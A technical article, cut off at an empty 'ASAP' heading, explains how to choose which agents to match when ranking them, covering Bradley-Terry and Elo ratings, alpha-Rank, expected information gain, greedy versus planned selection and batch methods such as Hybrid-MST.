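# Choosing which agents to match next when estimating a ranking: information gain, bandit rules and uniform sampling

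## The problem of ranking agents from a limited number of matches

Evaluators often rank competing systems by the results of playing them against each other. An agent is any system being compared, such as a chess program, a language model or a robot controller. A pairing is any two agents that could meet, and a match is one game or comparison between them. Chess federations have rated human players from match results for decades. AI developers adopted the practice partly because they lacked an alternative. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) observes that once programs have trained by self-play far beyond human level, only other programs can test them.

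One match is weak evidence of which agent is better, because the stronger agent may lose through an unlucky deal or starting position. Language models add more chance because they normally pick each word partly at random. Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, set 15 language models against each other in a small war game with a fresh random map for every match. Even on the same map, a replay would have produced different moves. Each match required paid calls to commercial models, so the sample was only 54 matches. Fifteen models form 105 pairings, so at least 51 pairings had no match at all. Ricci presents the resulting ranking as preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pairing in future, which would take at least 2,100 matches for 15 models.

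A group of n agents forms n(n−1)/2 pairings: 6 for four agents, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of matches needed for everyone to play everyone else. Schools face the same problem when they rank essays by having teachers judge them two at a time, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies. Games can require even more matches. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers Game Arena, a platform where language models play ten different games. For each game, it schedules the two seatings of each pairing separately, because moving first can be an advantage. Every new model then adds a pairing with each model already on the platform.

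An evaluator who can run only a limited number of matches therefore needs a selection rule, a procedure for choosing which two agents to match next. Uniform sampling matches every pair equally often regardless of the results, while adaptive sampling chooses the next pair based on earlier results.

Under either rule, evaluators use the matches to estimate a payoff matrix, a table with one row and one column per agent, whose entry M(i, j) is the expected result for agent i against agent j. If a draw counts as half a win, then M(i, j) + M(j, i) = 1, and an agent's expected score against a copy of itself is 1/2. Game theorists call this table a meta-game because it treats the choice of agent as a single move and leaves out what happens inside a match. Evaluators rarely know the true entries. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*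 that when there are many agents, they seldom all play each other often enough to give reliable statistics, and that errors in the estimated table carry through to the ranking.

One simple way to turn the table into a ranking is to average each row. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) does this by scoring an agent by its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the others. The score therefore depends on which other agents are included, and adding copies of an opponent that the agent beats will raise it.

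### One rating per agent

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the separate win rates with one number per agent. If agent i has rating θᵢ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The predicted probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating changes nothing. Equal ratings give each side a probability of 1/2. Evaluators usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The formula reaches a probability of 1 only when the rating gap is infinite, so an agent that has won every match has no finite best-fitting rating. In practice, evaluators add a penalty on extreme ratings to avoid this.

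A hundred agents have 4,950 pairwise win rates but only 99 independent rating differences, so a rating model has far fewer quantities to estimate. Ratings also make it possible to compare two agents that have never met, through the opponents they share. But Jayasinghe and colleagues note that the estimated ratings become unstable when few pairs have met or the network of meetings is poorly connected.

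Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 points to a 76% chance of winning. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. The classical system updates ratings after each match by the rule

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K(S − P),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the win probability that the ratings implied beforehand, and K is usually 16 or 32. If two players have equal ratings and K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Recent matches weigh more than old ones under this rule, which suits human players, whose strength drifts. A language model with fixed weights does not drift. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), LMArena, a public site that ranks language models from people's votes between pairs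 of answers, now fits a Bradley-Terry model that weights all comparisons equally and rescales the result to Elo's range. Game Arena also reports Bradley-Terry strengths on the Elo scale.

A single rating puts all agents in one order, but in some games no single order can predict who beats whom. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so ratings that predicted all three results would have to place rock above itself. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds for every match, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Playing more matches does not reduce this error, because it comes from the model and not from a lack of data.

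Balduzzi and colleagues prove exactly when one rating per agent can reproduce a payoff matrix. For every three agents i, j and k, the matrix must satisfy

log[M(i, j)/M(j, i)] + log[M(j, k)/M(k, j)] + log[M(k, i)/M(i, k)] = 0.

If each of three agents in a cycle beats the next 60% of the time, the log-odds sum to 3 × log 1.5, or about 1.22, and no set of ratings fits. The condition can also fail without a cycle. Suppose i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time. Ratings that match both figures imply that i beats k about 69% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, the predicted probabilities will be off, but a sensible fit will still put the agents in the right order. Cycles are a more serious problem because the ratings can then give the wrong favourite for a match.

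Cycles occur among real agents. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network, and the older Go program Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as other games where players have observed cycles.

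### α-Rank

α-Rank, the method of Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, scores agents without placing them on a line. It comes from a model of evolution. Every member of a population plays the same agent until a rare mutant appears that plays another one, and the mutant is more likely to take over if it does better. Over a long time the population spends more of its time on some agents than on others, and that share of time is the agent's score. The parameter α sets how strongly success favours a takeover. When α goes to infinity, only the direction of each result counts, and a 51% win rate has the same effect as a 100% win rate.

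Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, write out this infinite-α form for a single population and two-player games. It amounts to a random walk over the n agents. From agent i, the walk picks one of the other n−1 agents with equal probability. Call it j. The chance of moving to j in one step is then

- (1−ε)/(n−1) if j beats i more often than not,
- ε/(n−1) if i beats j more often than not,
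- 0.5/(n−1) if the two are even,

and with the remaining probability the walk stays at i. The perturbation ε is a small positive number. It lets the walk get from any agent to any other, which guarantees a unique stationary distribution: a set of weights, adding up to 1, that a further step of the walk leaves unchanged. The weights equal the long-run shares of time spent at each agent, and the α-Rank is their limit as ε shrinks to zero.

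In rock-paper-scissors the walk keeps circling, and each agent gets a third of the weight. The *α-Rank* documentation page for OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, shows 0.33 for all three. Elo also ties them, but unlike α-Rank's tie, Elo's implies that each agent has an even chance of winning every match. The three Go programs also form a cycle, so among themselves they would each get a third in the infinite-α form, however lopsided the individual results.

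A game from Rashid and colleagues with two good agents, G1 and G2, and two bad ones, B1 and B2, illustrates the full calculation. G2 beats G1 in 55% of their matches, both good agents always beat both bad ones, and the bad agents are equally likely to beat each other.

With n = 4, the rules above give these probabilities of moving from the row agent to the column agent:

| | G1 | G2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
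| G1 | (2−ε)/3 | (1−ε)/3 | ε/3 | ε/3 |
| G2 | ε/3 | 1−ε | ε/3 | ε/3 |
| B1 | (1−ε)/3 | (1−ε)/3 | (1+4ε)/6 | 1/6 |
| B2 | (1−ε)/3 | (1−ε)/3 | 1/6 | (1+4ε)/6 |

Under the stationary distribution, the flow into any agent or group of agents equals the flow out. Let b be the combined weight of B1 and B2. The walk moves from either good agent to a bad one with probability 2ε/3, and from either bad agent to a good one with probability 2(1−ε)/3. So (1−b) × 2ε/3 = b × 2(1−ε)/3, which gives b = ε. Let g be the weight of G2. The walk leaves G2 with probability ε and enters it from each of the other three agents with probability (1−ε)/3. So gε = (1−g)(1−ε)/3, which gives g = (1−ε)/(1+2ε). With ε at 0.01, the weights are about 0.971 for G2, 0.019 for G1 and 0.005 for each of the bad agents. As ε goes to zero, the weight of G2 goes to one, so the α-Rank in the order G1, G2, B1, B2 is (0, 1, 0, 0).

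If G1 had the slight edge in their meetings, G1 would get all the weight. The order of B1 and B2 doesn't affect the limit, because the walk hardly ever visits them. The good agents' wins over the bad ones do matter, but they are so one-sided that an evaluator learns them after very few matches. The result therefore depends on a five-point edge in one of the six pairings.

### What a close pairing costs

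Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a number of matches that is enough to detect such an edge. After N independent matches, the probability that the observed win rate is off by d or more is at most 2e^(−2Nd²). Setting this to 0.05 with d = 0.05 gives N = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738. So after 738 matches between G1 and G2, G2 will have won the majority with a probability of at least 95%. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation to the same two-sided error gives about 385 matches.

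The number of matches needed to distinguish a win rate from 50% grows with the inverse square of its distance from 50%. By the same bound, a 52.5% win rate requires 2,952 matches and a 51% win rate requires 18,445. If a good agent always beats a bad one, eight matches are enough.

Uniform sampling plays every pairing equally often, so if the deciding pairing needs 738 matches, the other five must get 738 each too, for a total of 4,428. Rashid and colleagues estimate that a chess match between programs takes roughly 40 minutes, based on a typical length of 40 moves at up to a minute each. At that pace, 738 matches played one after another take about 20 days, and 4,428 take about 123 days. If each match lasted two hours, as a full game of Dota 2 can, they would take about 61 days and just over a year. Running matches in parallel shortens the wait but uses the same amount of computing.

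Most of the extra matches are unnecessary. Eight matches are enough for each of the four one-sided pairings, and B1 against B2 needs none, so an evaluator who knew the payoff matrix beforehand could demonstrate the result with 770 matches. No evaluator knows the matrix at the start, but early results reveal much of it, and a selection rule can use them to assign later matches to the deciding pairing.

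Large sample counts like those in this toy game also arise with more agents. Rowland and colleagues simulated noisy results for ten agents that had learned to play soccer. Without adaptive sampling, α-Rank with a finite α needed on the order of a thousand samples for each entry of the payoff table before its scores were reasonably accurate.

### Best agent, top k or full order

Which matches matter most depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing one model for a product needs only the best agent. Someone who will test a few finalists more carefully needs the top k in any order. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes people using public leaderboards this way, to narrow the field before a costlier second stage. Someone publishing a league table needs the full order. Heckel and colleagues treat all three as one problem,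 sorting agents into groups of fixed sizes: the best agent and the rest, the top k and the rest, or n groups of one.

If an estimated top k is wrong, it ranks at least one outsider above an agent that belongs there. Among n agents, k(n−k) pairs have one agent in the top k and one outside it, and Goldberger and Rudi base their method on ruling out errors in these pairs. For the top ten of a hundred agents, that is 900 of the 4,950 pairs. Other matches can still be worth playing under a rating model, because a result between two outsiders makes both their ratings more precise.

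In the four-agent game, the number of matches needed varies by a factor of more than twenty depending on the goal. Finding the best agent takes the 738 matches between G1 and G2, plus a few more. Finding the top two takes only 32 matches, or less than a day of chess, because the only pairings between the top two and the bottom two are the four one-sided ones, which take eight matches each. No number of matches can establish the full order, because B1 and B2 are exactly even. Real agents are seldom exactly even, but separating two that are nearly so can use up almost any number of matches, and a long ranking is likely to contain several such pairs.

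Researchers commonly measure how far an estimated ranking is from the true one with the Kendall-tau distance, the number of pairs of agents that the two rankings put in opposite order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) also uses a normalised form, which divides this number by n(n−1)/2, the total number of pairs among n agents. The normalised distance is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for a complete reversal.

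The distance gives a mistake at the top the same weight as a mistake at the bottom. Suppose B1 were slightly better than B2, so that the true order was G2, G1, B1, B2. The estimates G1, G2, B1, B2 and G2, B1, G1, B2 each have one pair in the wrong order, so both have a normalised distance of 1/6. Yet only the first has the wrong winner, and only the second puts a bad agent in the top two.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore add a top-k identification error, the share of the true top k that is missing from the estimated top k. The first estimate has an error of 1 for k = 1 and 0 for k = 2, while the second has errors of 0 and 1/2. Their overall measure gives this error a weight of (n−k)/(n−1) and the remaining weight to the normalised Kendall-tau distance among the agents in the true top k. With k = 1 only the winner counts, and with k = n the measure is the Kendall-tau distance over the whole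 field. They also average this measure over every round of sampling, so if two methods end with the same ranking, the one that was closer to the true ranking along the way has the lower error.

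## Expected information gain as a rule for choosing the next match

An evaluator can use the results so far to compute how uncertain the ranking is, but can't compute its Kendall-tau error without the true ranking. A match's expected information gain is the average amount by which it would reduce uncertainty about the ranking, and the selection rule is to play the match with the largest gain next.

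The rule requires a belief, a probability distribution over whatever the evaluator does not know. That may be the payoffs, the ratings or only the order of the agents. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. If the possibilities θ have probabilities P(θ), the entropy in bits is

H(θ) = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ).

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and six equally likely orders of three agents have 2.58 bits. A belief split 80 to 20 between two possibilities has 0.722 bits, and a certain belief has 0 bits.

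### Averaging over the possible results

To value a match before playing it, the evaluator works through its possible outcomes y:

1. Find the predicted probability of each outcome, P(y) = Σ P(θ) P(y | θ), where the sum runs over θ.
2. Imagine that y has happened and update the belief by Bayes' rule, P(θ | y) = P(θ) P(y | θ) / P(y).
3. Compute the entropy of the updated belief, H(θ | y).
4. Average these entropies, weighting each by P(y), and subtract the average from the current entropy.

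The result is

expected gain = H(θ) − Σ P(y) H(θ | y).

The evaluator repeats this for every pairing, plays the match with the highest value, updates the belief on the real result and starts again.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better agent, C is certainly the worst of the three, and the better agent in any pairing wins 80% of matches. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If A plays B, each has a predicted win probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A win for A raises the probability that A is better to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, which reduces the entropy to 0.722 bits. A win for B reduces it by the same amount, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. If A plays C instead, A wins 80% of the time under either order, so neither result changes the probability that A is better than B, and the expected gain is zero.

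If A wins the first match against B, the expected information gain from a second match is only about 0.18 bits. Another win for A, which has a probability of 0.68, would raise the probability that A is better to 0.94 and reduce the entropy to 0.32 bits. A win for B would return that probability to 0.5 and the entropy to 1 bit. A single result can therefore increase uncertainty, but the expected entropy after a match is never higher than the entropy before it.

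The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), drawing on Claude Shannon's information theory. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he later included it in a more general theory in which the experimenter maximises expected utility, and information is one possible utility. The distinction matters to a company choosing a single model, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on how much harm a wrong choice would do.

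### The same quantity from the side of the outcome

The expected gain can also be written as a sum over all combinations of θ and y:

Σ P(θ, y) log₂ [P(θ | y) / P(θ)].

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals P(θ, y) / [P(θ) P(y)]. With that substitution, the sum is the standard definition of the mutual information between θ and y. Mutual information is symmetric, so the match result carries as much information about the truth as the truth carries about the result. It is zero only when the two are independent. The same ratio also equals P(y | θ) / P(y), which leads to a second formula:

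expected gain = H(y) − Σ P(θ) H(y | θ).

The expected information gain is the entropy of the outcome minus the expected entropy of the outcome given the truth. For A against B, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit beforehand. Given which agent is better, the outcome probabilities are 80% and 20%, which leaves an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the gain is again 0.278 bits. For A against C, both terms are 0.722 bits, so the gain is zero.

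Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the second formula to reduce the computation. With a hundred agents and no draws, the first formula requires 9,900 imagined updates, one for each result of each of the 4,950 pairings. The second requires only the current belief and the entropies of wins and losses. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the gain is large when each remaining possibility makes one outcome very likely but the possibilities differ on which outcome that is. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, used a third equivalent form, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far each result would move the belief.

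The second term distinguishes expected information gain from the simpler rule of playing the match whose outcome is hardest to predict. Suppose there are two more agents, D and E, that the evaluator knows are exactly equal. The outcome of their match has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, but its entropy given the truth is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. At the start, the simpler rule rates this match equal to A against B. After A and B have played once, the outcome of their next match has an entropy of only 0.90 bits, so the simpler rule would choose D against E every time from then on.

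Houlsby and colleagues saw this kind of failure in classification experiments, where the program chooses which data points a person should label. The simpler rule did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes. The two rules are identical when there is no noise. They performed equally well on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Most matches between agents are noisy, so the difference between the rules matters more for ranking.

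The calculation also depends on the assumed win rate. If the better of A and B wins only 55% of matches, the first match is expected to provide 0.007 bits of information, compared with 0.278 bits at 80%. An evaluator who wrongly assumes 80% will also become certain too soon. When A is three wins ahead, they will calculate a 98% probability that A is better, when the correct figure is 65%. The rule will then select other pairings even though it is still unclear whether A or B is better. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) warns that the method can only be as good as its model of the data, and that simpler heuristics may work better when no accurate model is available.

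### Gain about what?

Rainforth and colleagues point out that an experimenter can define the gain for almost any unknown quantity. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) contrasts Lindley's measure, which concerns a model's parameters, with a similar measure for its predictions. In ranking, the choice of quantity can determine whether the rule adapts to match results at all.

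Take the payoffs as the target, and suppose the belief about each one is an independent Gaussian distribution with variance v. A match gives a reading of one payoff with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log₂(2πe v), and the reading reduces the variance from v to v′, where 1/v′ = 1/v + 1/σ². The gain is therefore

½ log₂(v / v′) = ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²).

This formula does not depend on the match results. If all the payoffs start with the same variance and have the same noise, v depends only on how many times the pairing has been played, and it is largest for the pairing with the fewest matches. The rule therefore plays every pairing once, then every pairing a second time, and so on, which amounts to a round robin, or uniform sampling in a fixed order. Rashid and colleagues note this equivalence and use the rule as a baseline. With an initial variance of 1 and a noise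 variance of 0.5, which they use in the four-agent game, the first match of a pairing has an expected information gain of 0.79 bits, the second 0.37 and the third 0.24.

The rule behaves nearly the same way with win/loss outcomes as with Gaussian ones. After k matches, the variance of the belief about a win rate p is roughly p(1−p)/k, and the noise variance of one match is p(1−p). The ratio of the two is about 1/k for any p, so the rule gives a lopsided pairing almost as many matches as a close one.

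If the target is the order of the two agents, the gain behaves quite differently. Consider three pairings that have each had 100 matches, and an evaluator who began by treating every win rate as equally likely. One more match would bring these gains, in bits:

| Record so far | Gain about the win rate | Gain about which agent is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 0.0060 | 0.0000 |
| 55–45 | 0.0070 | 0.0031 |
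| 50–50 | 0.0070 | 0.0045 |

For the last column, the exact win rate is what Houlsby and colleagues call a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the results but is not of interest. The evaluator averages over it before computing the entropies. In the 55–45 pairing, for example, the leading agent's average win rate is 56% if it is better and 47% if it is not. These figures are close, so a single match gives little information about whether the agent is better.

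The 50–50 row shows a risk in making the full order the target. The gain is highest when the record is most even, so in the four-agent game the rule would use much of the match budget on B1 and B2, the two equal bad agents. This didn't happen with the earlier pair, D and E, because the evaluator already knew they were equal. If the target is the best agent, matches between the bad agents bring almost no gain once both have clearly lost to the good ones. Rashid and colleagues make α-Rank the target for a similar reason.

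Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, aim to identify the best language model. Their method, Select-LLM, chooses test questions instead of pairings. A person writes a reference answer to the chosen question, and the evaluator scores every model's response against it. Summing over all conceivable reference answers is impossible, so they approximate the expected information gain by how much the models' responses differ, giving more weight to models that are more likely to be the best. A question on which the leading candidates agree therefore has a low value. On all 23 datasets tested, Select-LLM identified the best model with fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative, and with up to 81.8% fewer.

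Under a rating model, matches against shared opponents also give information about the difference between two agents. However, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) proves that, among pairs that have not yet played, a direct match between the two agents reduces the uncertainty about their difference most. The result holds in a linear model, where the uncertainty depends only on which pairs have played. If i and j have each played k once and have no other connection, the variance of their estimated difference is twice the noise variance of one match, and a direct match reduces it to 2/3 of the noise variance. Choosing which difference to estimate is harder, and the proof does not address it.

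### One match at a time or several ahead

The rule is greedy, or myopic, because it picks the best next match as if no others would follow. This can fail when two matches are useful only in combination. Suppose all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely, the better agent always wins, and the evaluator wants to know only whether A is in the middle. The probability that A is in the middle is 1/3, so the entropy is 0.918 bits. If A beats B, three orders remain, and A is in the middle in one of them. The same is true if A loses. The other two pairings also leave the probability at 1/3, so every possible first match has a gain of zero. But A's matches against B and C together give the answer, because A is in the middle exactly when it wins one and loses the other.

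Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, describe the same pattern with two coin flips, where neither flip alone reveals whether the coins match but both together do. In the three-agent case, a greedy evaluator has no reason to prefer any first match over another, even over one between two unrelated agents. An evaluator who stops when no single match seems worth running would stop immediately. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) warns of this error in medical diagnosis, where a pair of tests may justify its cost even though neither test does alone.

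Krause and Guestrin also show that this problem is ruled out if the observations are independent given the target. A set chosen greedily then yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. Match results normally satisfy this condition when the target is the full set of payoffs or ratings, but may not when it is a summary such as a ranking. In the three-agent case, if A ranks in the middle, a win over B implies a loss to C, so the two results are dependent.

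The 63% guarantee applies to sets of matches chosen in advance. It relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an observation is never worth more after other observations than before them. Expected gain loses this property when the choice of each match depends on earlier results, as *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) notes. In the 80% example, a match between A and B is worth 0.278 bits at first, 0.18 bits after A wins the first match, and 0.278 bits again if B wins the second.

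Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that the greedy rule can need far more tests than the best adaptive strategy when the target is only a class of possibilities, as a ranking is a class of payoff matrices. When tests are noiseless and the target is the complete truth, the rule's expected number of tests is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. For six equally likely orders, that factor is 2.8. This guarantee does not hold when the target is a class. In their counterexample, one test gives no information about the class but makes a group of other tests informative. With 1,024 classes, that test and ten others find the answer by binary search. All eleven have zero gain at the start, so the greedy rule checks the classes one at a time and needs more than 500 tests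 on average.

One proposal replaces entropy with a probability-weighted count of the pairs of possibilities that belong to different classes and that the results have not yet separated. In the three-agent case there are eight such pairs, because A is in the middle in two orders and not in the other four. Any first match among the three leaves only two of these pairs, so the count falls even though entropy does not. A greedy rule based on this count needs an expected number of matches that is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum.

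The alternative is to plan several matches ahead, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairings and therefore 91,125 possible sequences of three matches, before counting the possible results. Rashid and colleagues prove that their method converges on an answer if it plans the whole sequence of matches, but they use the greedy rule in practice and acknowledge that the proof does not cover it. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) moves the computation to an earlier stage by training a neural network to choose experiments that maximise the total gain over a whole sequence.

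Planning has produced large benefits in some settings. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) simulated a vehicle searching for the source of a drifting contaminant. The planned policy earned an average reward of 0.15, against 0.07 for the greedy one, which first drove the wrong way and then lost reward chasing the plume. Playing one match does not usually increase the resources another needs, so planning can save less in this way when ranking agents. The 2013 paper on value of information cites an early study of diagnosing congenital heart disease, which found that one-step choices did not significantly reduce accuracy. Greedy choice is therefore a reasonable default for ranking, provided that the evaluator does not treat a gain of zero as proof that further matches are useless.

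### When matches differ in price

Some matches may cost more than others because they use a language model with a higher price per call or because the games last longer. The usual adjustment is to divide each match's expected gain by its cost and play the match with the highest ratio, which is how Golovin and colleagues state the greedy rule. For example, a $1 match with an expected gain of 0.18 bits would be played before a $3 match with an expected gain of 0.278 bits, because the $3 match yields only about 0.09 bits per dollar.

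Choosing matches by the ratio of information gain to cost can be a poor use of a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is $10 and there are two pairings whose results never vary, so replaying a match gives no new information. The evaluator is already 97% sure of the first result, and that match costs $1 for 0.19 bits. The evaluator considers both outcomes of the second match equally likely, and that match costs $10 for 1 bit. The first has almost twice the ratio, but after playing it the evaluator can't afford the second.

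Krause and Guestrin solve this by trying every starting set of three observations, completing each with the ratio rule and keeping the best result. Under their independence condition, this restores the 63% guarantee for observations with different costs, but the computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of candidate observations instead of the square. A simpler algorithm's computing time still grows with the square, but its guarantee is only half as large.

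## Computing information gain when each agent has a single rating

Evaluators who use one rating per agent usually give each rating its own Gaussian prior. After a match, they multiply the prior by the probability of the result, which under the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic function of the rating difference. The product is not Gaussian, so they have to integrate numerically over all n ratings to find its mean, variance or entropy. The same is true of models that replace the logistic function with a probit curve, which is the cumulative Gaussian.

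Before each match, the selection rule must compute how the ratings would be updated after either result of every possible pairing, which makes 39,800 updates for 200 agents. Random sampling can approximate each updated belief closely. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each set of ratings in proportion to its probability. Jayasinghe and colleagues use Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds auxiliary random variables so that the ratings can be drawn from Gaussians. Repeating such a procedure thousands of times per match is slow, so *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, a software specification, picks pairs with a fast approximation and runs a full sampling fit only occasionally.

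A match result depends on the ratings only through the difference between the two agents' ratings, so its mutual information with all n ratings equals its mutual information with that difference. The evaluator can therefore compute the information gain as a one-dimensional integral over its belief about the difference.

### Close matches and uncertain ones

Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of a result responds to a small change in an unknown quantity. For the rating difference in a Bradley-Terry match, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first agent wins. An even match has a Fisher information of 0.25, a 75–25 match 0.19, a 90–10 match 0.09 and a 99–1 match about 0.01. An evaluator therefore needs about 278 matches at 90–10 to measure a rating difference as precisely as with 100 even matches.

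After N matches, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(N p(1 − p)) on the natural-logarithm scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, where 1 unit equals 174 Elo points. After 100 matches, the error is about 35 Elo points for an even pairing and 58 for a 90–10 pairing. Close matches are therefore best for measuring ratings, but it is still easiest to tell which agent is better when the pairing is one-sided. The gap in the 90–10 pairing is 382 points, so an error of 58 leaves no real doubt about the order.

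Before the matches, the evaluator does not know p. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020), in *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, developed a selection algorithm that allows for the uncertainty in the estimates. Expected information gain does so by averaging over the belief about the difference. If that belief is Gaussian, one match brings these gains, in bits:

| Win rate at the estimated difference | Standard deviation of 87 Elo | Standard deviation of 174 Elo |
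|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.041 | 0.135 |
| 90–10 | 0.017 | 0.070 |

At equal uncertainty, the even pairing yields at least about twice as much information as the 90–10 pairing. But the 90–10 pairing with the wide belief yields more information than the even pairing with the narrow one. An evaluator who always matched neighbours in the current ranking would miss such informative uneven pairings.

### Earlier methods

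Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, applied the criterion to whole tournament rounds. They used an optimisation method from graph theory to find the set of pairings that maximises the expected Kullback-Leibler gain. In simulations, they compared their design with random pairing and with a system used at chess tournaments.

Later work turned to people's judgments collected online, where some of the judges are careless. The Crowd-BT method of Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each annotator k a reliability ηₖ, the probability of reporting the true preference. The chance that annotator k prefers i to j is then

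ηₖ p + (1 − ηₖ)(1 − p).

An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 is guessing, so the answers carry no information. If the reliability is 0, the annotator is always wrong and the model reverses the answers. Crowd-BT chooses the pair and the annotator together, picking the combination with the largest sum of the expected change in the two ratings and γ times the expected change in the belief about the annotator. After each answer, it uses closed-form approximations to update only those two ratings and that annotator's reliability.

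Chen and colleagues had 624 annotators judge which of two texts was harder to read, collecting 12,728 comparisons among 491 documents. With γ set to 5, Crowd-BT reached 98% of the best accuracy after 1,400 comparisons, while random selection took 7,250.

Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid-MST*, fit the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood and approximate the belief by a Gaussian centred on the fitted ratings. The curvature of the log-likelihood at that point gives a covariance matrix Σ, and the difference between agents i and j has variance

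Σᵢᵢ + Σⱼⱼ − 2Σᵢⱼ.

They then compute the one-dimensional integral for each pairing as a weighted sum over 30 points.

### Choosing a batch with a spanning tree

A rule that picks one match at a time leaves the other agents idle until the result arrives. Picking a batch of matches reduces this idle time, but the batch's exact joint gain takes a lot of computation because k matches have 2ᵏ possible combinations of results. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) computed mutual information only for batches of up to 12 comparisons, and a batch of 12 has 4,096 combinations.

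Li and colleagues treat the agents as points and the pairings as lines between them, and give each line a weight of 1 divided by the pairing's gain. They play the pairings in the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 lines that connects all n agents with the lowest total weight. Suppose the pairings among four agents have these gains in bits: A–B 0.20, B–C 0.10, A–C 0.08, C–D 0.05, B–D 0.04 and A–D 0.02. Playing the three pairings with the highest gains would leave out D. The tree contains A–B, B–C and C–D. It excludes A–C because A–B and B–C already connect those agents.

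Theory gives some support for this choice. According to *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022), the smallest sets of pairings from which an evaluator can estimate all Bradley-Terry ratings are trees, and the best trees are paths under a standard criterion, which minimises the volume of the joint uncertainty about the ratings. With equal numbers of matches per pairing, the best tree has the largest product of p(1 − p) values and is the path that links each agent to its neighbours in rating. The tree built from the information gains is the same path if every rating difference is equally uncertain.

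The evaluator can run all n − 1 matches in parallel and computes the gains once per batch. With 100 items on a laptop, Li and colleagues' tree mode took about 30 milliseconds per pair, compared with 3 seconds for Crowd-BT or for their one-at-a-time version. One-at-a-time choice was generally more accurate until the number of comparisons equalled the number of pairings. After that, tree mode was more accurate, especially when many votes were wrong, so the hybrid method switches to it at that point.

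In a simulation with 60 items and 10% of votes reversed, Hybrid-MST needed about 75% to 77% fewer comparisons to match the accuracy of comparing every pair 15 times. Another method, Hodge-active, needed 85% fewer when accuracy was measured by rank order, but its reduction was smaller than Hybrid-MST's when accuracy was measured by the ratings themselves.

### ASAP

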